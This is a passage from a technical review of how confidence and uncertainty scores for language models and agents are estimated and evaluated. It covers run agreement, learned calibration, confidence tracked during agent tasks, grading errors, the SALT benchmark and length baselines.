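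Comparing the actions in two runs is more direct than comparing their final messages, which are a weak basis because "I've processed your refund" may not match what the agent did. If one run uses the search, messaging and refund tools and another uses the search, messaging and exchange tools, they share two of four tools and have an agreement of 0.5. But this measure ignores the details of each action, so two runs that refund different orders can have an agreement of 1.

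An LLM judge can consider those details, and its score reached 0.868 for one model on the flight tasks. There were only 50 flight tasks, so the individual figures for them are imprecise. For GPT-4o mini on telecoms tasks, the judge's score fell to 0.342. Only 11% of those runs succeeded, so the judge was mostly comparing failed runs with each other.

An agent can repeat a task three more times in a simulator, but it can't rebook a real passenger three times to see whether the results agree. Bouchard and Chauhan also tried keeping the conversation fixed and sampling only the next action. This gave an AUROC of at most 0.588, so agreement on the next action was a much weaker signal than agreement over whole runs.

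Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, combine the steps with a learned model instead of a single chosen rule. They calculate 48 features from the token log-probabilities of a run, including how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, its level at the start and end, and the length of the run. A linear model multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. They chose a simple model because labelled runs are expensive. With 100 to 400 examples, it did better and varied less than neural networks on simple factual questions.

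The table compares the version that drops unhelpful features with two other methods. Temperature scaling is a one-parameter correction that also uses labelled examples.

| Method | Simple facts, ECE | Simple facts, AUROC | Graduate science, ECE | Graduate science, AUROC | Humanity's Last Exam, ECE | Humanity's Last Exam, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
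| Last step's token probabilities, temperature-scaled | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
| Learned from the whole run | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

The most striking result, the fall in ECE on Humanity's Last Exam, came with almost no improvement in ranking successful runs above failed ones. Temperature scaling normally moves a confidence towards or away from 50% without crossing it, so it can't bring high confidence below 50%, even on an exam that agents usually fail. A correction that could also lower all the scores might have closed much of the gap in ECE. The gain in AUROC on graduate science questions is better evidence that the course of a run contains extra information.

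The learned weights transferred well between similar tasks. A model trained on simple facts had an ECE of 0.070 on questions that combine several facts, compared with 0.082 for one trained on those questions. It did much worse on graduate science, with an ECE of 0.304 compared with 0.102 for a model trained on that task.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a general version on seven datasets and tested it on GAIA, a set of harder tasks for AI assistants. Its ECE was better than that of the version trained on GAIA itself (0.118 against 0.142), but its AUROC was worse (0.647 against 0.686). Its Brier score of 0.245 was only slightly better than the 0.25 that would result from giving every task a score of 0.5. The general version was therefore little help in predicting which individual GAIA runs would succeed.

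### Updating confidence during the work

A score for a finished run comes too late to stop a harmful action. An estimate made during the run could stop one, if it falls more for runs that are going to fail. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 programming tasks that required changes to several files. Before the work began, a second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success after reading the code, which it could not run. The researchers collected further estimates at three points during the work and after it. The table shows the average estimates as percentages.

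| Model | Actual success | Before | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | After | After, told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35 | 70 | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 | 47 |

Confidence fell during the work, but the averages for successful and failed runs stayed within five percentage points of each other, so the falling estimates were little help in deciding which runs to stop. Seeing the finished code raised the estimates again. In one case, a reviewer gave a plausible patch an 82% chance of success, but it failed. The estimate before the work had been 45% and came with a correct description of the main risk.

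For all three models, AUROC was slightly higher for estimates made before the work (0.53 to 0.64) than for those made after it (0.51 to 0.58), but with only 100 tasks, none of the differences was statistically significant. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. For GPT-5.2 Codex, it lowered the estimates for good and bad patches by about the same amount, so ordinary recalibration would have worked at least as well. For the other two models, it lowered the estimates more for bad patches, but this difference was not statistically significant either. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may judge their own work better.

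Lin and colleagues propose a protocol for testing such running estimates. At every step, the agent states its chance of completing the task. The analyst compares these estimates with the eventual outcomes to compute an ECE over all the steps, which Lin and colleagues call TC-ECE, and also reports the average signed error at each step. Finally, the analyst compares the estimates with a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken so far. The baseline can't use the final length of the run, which is unknown while the run is in progress.

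The signs of the errors matter because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. When Qwen 2.5 32B searched for answers to 300 questions, its estimates were 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. The overall TC-ECE of 0.125 does not show this shift. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly (72% against 66%), but its TC-ECE was higher, at 0.248, and it was overconfident at every step.

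On the longer household tasks, stated confidence ranked runs worse than a simple count of steps.

| Score during the run | Qwen3.5 9B, AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of completing the task | 0.533 | 0.293 |
| Product of the step confidences so far | 0.732 | 0.662 |
| Number of steps taken | 0.755 | 0.768 |

Successful runs ended early, while failing ones continued towards the 50-step limit, so run length again helped predict success. The product of step confidences shrinks with every step, so it may have done well largely because it reflected the number of steps. But on the shorter search task, step count predicted the success of Gemini's runs no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.495, and stated confidence ranked them better.

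In the last ten steps of the household tasks, the stated chance of success was too high by 42 percentage points for Qwen and 83 for Llama. In the programming tasks, confidence fell sharply and Claude became underconfident. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies measured confidence at different points. Kaddour and colleagues compared programming runs at the same fraction of their length, whereas the only household runs left after 40 steps were those that hadn't finished, and most of these failed. An agent that ignored how long it had been trying would become overconfident even if its estimate stayed the same.

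### When to interrupt

A well-calibrated estimate of an agent's chance of error isn't enough to decide whether to interrupt it. Lin and colleagues compare the expected utility of stepping in with that of letting the agent continue. Suppose two agents each have a 30% chance of making a mistake at the next step, and asking a person would prevent the mistake but lower utility by 5 points. One agent is about to open a file, where a mistake would lower utility by 2 points. Asking would prevent an expected loss of only 0.6 points, so it isn't worthwhile. The other is about to email a customer, where a mistake would lower utility by 100 points. Asking would prevent an expected loss of 30 points, but only if it happens before the email is sent.

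## How far can the tests of uncertainty scores be trusted?

Every test of a confidence score compares it with labels that mark which outputs are good. The labels come from people, word-matching rules or language models, and some of them are wrong. Wrong labels distort the test most when whatever causes the errors also affects the score.

### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose half of a set of answers are right, and a careless grader flips each label with probability p. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, derive the effect on AUROC:

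measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

If p is 0.1, a score with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.74, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 has a measured AUROC of 0.66. Both move towards 0.5, but the better score still has the higher AUROC.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that grading errors related to an uncertainty score are worse than unrelated ones because they can change how scores rank against each other. For example, if half of 100 short answers and half of 100 long ones are right, a score that just ranks short answers above long ones is useless. But if the grader wrongly rejects 20 of the 50 correct long answers because of their extra words, it marks 50 short answers and only 30 long ones as correct, so the score appears to predict correctness.

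| Score | True AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers short answers | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Useful, unrelated to length | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Only 20 of the 200 labels are wrong, but they shrink the useful score's lead from 0.20 to 0.06.

Word-matching graders make this kind of error. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that an answer and a reference share in the same order. Its F1 version combines the share of the answer's words that match with the share of the reference's words that match. If the reference is "Edinburgh", the answer "Edinburgh" gets a 1, but "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" gets only 0.29. According to Santilli and colleagues, several well-known studies, including those that introduced semantic entropy and SAR, counted an answer as right if its ROUGE-L F1 reached 0.5. That threshold would mark the full sentence wrong, although it is correct. The summed log-probability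 also tends to be lower for longer answers, so a test with these labels overstates how well that score identifies wrong answers.

Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty methods using seven graders, four small models and four sets of short questions. Scores based only on answer length did about as well as real methods when the grader compared words or embeddings, but came last when a language model did the grading. The language-model graders also agreed most closely with people, who judged 450 of the answers.

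Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend LLM judges, checked against human labels for each new task. But the same factor can also influence both a judge's grades and a confidence score, most obviously if the same model grades the answers and helps to compute the score. Their experiments used only single-sentence answers, so the length effect may be much larger or smaller for reports.

### The choice of grader can change the winner

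Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the most favourable grader for each method to find out how much this choice could help. The table shows how often each method was among the best three on sets of short questions.

| Method | Average over several LLM judges | Most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 13% | 50% |
| Average log-probability | 13% | 44% |
| Summed log-probability of the greedy answer (G-NLL) | 38% | 69% |
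| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |

They address this by calculating AUROC separately with several judges and prompts, then averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the estimated performance could be as high as 0.04, as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than ten reduced it little further.

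The paper also used tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that must pass tests. No method was best on every task. Normalising for length made the scores worse in nearly every setting. This supports using the plain sum, although three of the paper's four authors had also proposed G-NLL.

Averaging over judges can't remove an error that all the judges make. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) looked at 26 answers that were wrong according to a dataset's reference answers but right according to human annotators. LLM judges with only the references gave these answers average marks of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1. Judges that also had retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

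Such errors can lead a developer to choose the wrong calibration. Suppose a model states 100% confidence in a correct answer, and recalibration lowers the score to 0.72. With the right label, the squared errors are 0 before recalibration and 0.08 after. If the grader marks the answer as wrong, the squared errors become 1 and 0.52, so the recalibrated score looks much better.

Feng and colleagues found that, in a test on 141 answers, exact matching rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so every labelling error favoured lower confidence. The chosen corrections improved the Brier score by 0.239 under these labels but worsened it by 0.103 under human labels. With the corrections, a system that accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 would have accepted 57 fewer correct answers per 100 and rejected only eight more wrong ones. On a new set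 of questions, the corrections worsened the score under human labels by only 0.017, which was not statistically significant, so the size of the problem varies a lot.

These were short factual answers, but claim-level tests could have a similar problem. If Wikipedia omits a true but obscure detail, a grader that relies on Wikipedia may mark a claim about it as unsupported. Other sampled biographies probably omit the detail too, so a consistency-based score will be low. The test then counts the low score as correct even though the claim is true.

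### Long answers with only one correct version

Amit and colleagues avoid grading errors by using tasks where only one complete output is correct. In their benchmark, SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target), programs generate the problems and their solutions, so there are always new problems that a model can't have memorised. The main results cover six tasks and more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

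| Task | What the model writes | Average number of units in the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DNA translation | The complement of each letter in a DNA sequence | 97 |
| Kronecker product | Each entry of one matrix multiplied by each entry of another | 29 |
| First-order logic | The truth value of every variable that follows from some formulas | 21 |
| Words collection | All the words of one kind in a passage, such as colours, in order | 20 |
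| Code | The output of a Python function | 13 |
| Matrix multiplication | The product of two matrices | 3 |

A unit is the smallest part that means something by itself, such as a matrix entry or a word. A program compares each unit with the one at the same position in the correct answer, and also grades whole lines, such as the rows of a matrix. The tasks are harder than they look. On average, only 38% of the units were right in DNA translation, 40% in logic and 68% in code.

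### Ranking across answers and within one answer

SALT measures ranking in two ways. Macro-AUROC compares correct units with incorrect ones from any answer to the same task, while micro-AUROC compares only units from the same answer. A score can do well on macro-AUROC just by separating hard problems from easy ones.

| Answer | Right units | Wrong units | Score for every unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
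| Hard problem | 1 | 9 | 0.4 |

Pooling these 20 units gives a macro-AUROC of 0.90. The micro-AUROC is 0.5, because every unit in an answer has the same score. This score would help an editor decide which of two reports to check, but not which sentence in it to check first.

On SALT's small units, many models had a micro-AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7, so their token probabilities were often little better than chance at locating the errors in an answer. When Amit and colleagues pooled the answers, lines were easier to rank than small units. A system might therefore be able to flag a doubtful row of a matrix but not the wrong number in it. The difference between lines and small units was small for DNA translation and much larger for collecting words, and Amit and colleagues don't claim to have a full explanation.

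These tests use macro-AUROC on lines as their main measure of ranking because it gives the clearest signal. Their comparisons of scores and models therefore don't necessarily apply to finding errors within one answer.

### Which scores did best?

The sum of a unit's token log-probabilities ranked units best. The highest token probability in a unit was the best calibrated score, but only slightly better than several others. Length may again have helped the sum, since larger numbers can take more tokens to write and may also be harder to calculate.

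Scores based on token probabilities beat verbalised ones, including P(True), on calibration and ranking. Amit and colleagues got verbalised scores for individual units by listing all of an answer's units in a single prompt, which may be harder for a model than considering them one at a time.

Raw token probabilities became less reliable as an answer went on. The expected calibration error of the average token probability rose from about 0.2 near the start to more than 0.5 near the end. Binned calibration, which replaces each score with the share of correct training units in its bin, reduced the error most overall.

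Binned calibration can harm ranking. Suppose 60% of the training units with scores from 0.8 to 0.9 were right, but only 55% of those with scores from 0.9 to 1. After calibration, a unit scored 0.95 ranks below one scored 0.85, and all the units within a bin are tied. Amit and colleagues report the best calibration method for each measure separately, so their best ECE and best AUROC may come from different versions of a score.

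Reasoning before answering made models more accurate, but made their uncertainty scores worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Amit and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same size and architecture, and ordinary models with and without a prompt to reason step by step. They report relative improvements of 78% in accuracy and 61% in expected calibration error (ECE), and a relative fall of 23% in AUROC, which measures ranking. Calibration improved because accuracy rose, and reasoning had no significant further effect on it.

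The size of the fall in AUROC is uncertain. An appendix gives median falls of about 2% for the prompt, 5% for reasoning models and 12% for both together. An AUROC of 0.80 would drop to 0.62 after a 23% fall, but only to 0.76 after a 5% fall.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, offers a possible reason for the fall. The study switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models, so each model's weights were the same in both conditions, and fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six signals. For the 8B model, a high probability for the final answer raised the predicted chance of correctness with reasoning off but lowered it with reasoning on. By the time a reasoning model writes its final answer, its earlier text has largely settled what that answer will be, so the probability measures how firmly the model settled on it, which may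 have little to do with whether it is right. The effect did not reverse for the 32B model.

### How early errors affect later ones

When Amit and colleagues edited partly written DNA answers, adding errors lowered the chance that the next letter was right by an average of 23 percentage points, and correcting errors raised it by 12.

The accuracy of the whole earlier text had about twice the effect of the accuracy of the last ten letters, after adjusting each for the other. Checking only the most recent part of an answer would therefore miss much of the risk.

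The chance of a correct letter also fell as the answer got longer, even at the same level of earlier accuracy. About 95% of this fall had happened by the 67th letter. For an answer with no errors so far, the estimated chance that the next letter was right fell from 92% at the start to 23% at the greatest length. Amit and colleagues didn't vary length independently, so this association doesn't show that length caused the fall.

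These experiments used only the DNA task, where changing one letter doesn't change what the next one should be. Because the sequences use only four different letters, wrong letters may make it hard for a model to keep track of its position. This problem is less likely in ordinary prose.

### What exact answers leave out

SALT's tasks contain no paraphrase, so they can't test whether a score mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about facts. They also don't require any judgement of importance or creativity. Every matrix entry counts equally, unlike the findings of a drug trial. The benchmark can hardly separate correctness from completeness either, because the share of written units that were right and the share of required units that the model supplied had an average correlation of 0.98.

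Because answers are graded by position, one missing word can also make every later word count as wrong, as when the correct list is "red blue green black" and the model writes "blue green black". The model probably gives low uncertainty to a colour that is in the passage, so shifted lists may explain some of the poor ranking within answers. Amit and colleagues also tried matching the model's answer to the correct one with gaps allowed, which raised measured accuracy, especially in logic. They kept grading by position for their main results because a correct value in the wrong place is often a real error, as in a matrix.

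Some of the outputs are also fairly short, since the average matrix product has only three entries. There is some evidence that the results carry over to other tasks. At the line level, the ranking of the scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE with their ranking on AIME, a set of competition maths problems. Agreement with MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, was weak. Neither comparison involves summaries, plans or stories.

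### Checks for a sound test

A test should include a baseline that uses only the length of the answer. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compared 46 uncertainty methods on four tasks. On one task, where people had marked passages that the source text didn't support, counting the tokens in Llama 2 13B's responses had an AUROC of 0.75, better than any of the 46 methods. In *VLM-UQBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, answer length was better than semantic entropy at distinguishing questions with uncertainty in the image from clean ones. The AUROCs on three models were 0.78 to 0.87 for length and 0.67 to 0.77 for semantic entropy.

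A strong length baseline doesn't prove that the labels are biased. Agnimo and colleagues counted a response as bad if it had even one unsupported passage, and a longer response has more chances to include one. Althoubi graded answers by exact match, so no grader could favour shorter wording, yet length still had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended maths. It was much less useful on multiple-choice questions, where its AUROC was 0.52 to 0.80. Still, a new score that does no better than length may be measuring only length.

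Comparing answers of similar length shows whether a score adds any information beyond length. In Llama 2 13B's responses, the share with unsupported passages rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Within each fifth, the AUROC of length was close to chance, as it was in a similar test by Braun and colleagues. In *UMAS* (2026), which scores systems of several cooperating models, sorting the answers into four length bands lowered the AUROC of length from 66% to 56%, but that of the paper's own score only from 74% to 69%.

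This check can also show that a signal depends on length when it doesn't appear to. Althoubi counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in the 8B model's maths solutions. Longer solutions contain more of these words, and removing the effect of length lowered the count's AUROC from 0.81 to 0.47.

Labels should come from more than one source, and the sources should be likely to make different mistakes, because two judges with the same incomplete reference answers will often reject the same correct answers. Agnimo and colleagues repeated part of their test with a judge from a different model family. On long factual responses, the second judge marked fewer claims as unsupported than the first, but the comparison between uncertainty methods hardly changed because the two judges ranked the responses similarly. Human labels for a sample of answers can reveal errors that both judges make.

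The label source should also suit the decision the score will support. Althoubi tested whether weighting votes by confidence scores could improve majority voting, in which a model answers a question several times and the most common answer wins. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and dataset did significantly better than giving every answer an equal vote, although several scores had a good AUROC. The weighting almost never changed the winning answer.

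Uncertainty scores should be tested separately on each quality, because a score can rank summaries well on one quality and worse than chance on another, as He and colleagues found. Even tests of factual reliability can rank uncertainty methods differently. In the study by Agnimo and colleagues, the order of the methods on one task was almost unrelated to their order on another, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.09 to 0.13 (where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). To test a completeness score for summaries of drug trials, an analyst would need summaries that people had checked for missing findings. The analyst would also need to compare the score with summary length alone, since a longer summary usually has room for more findings.
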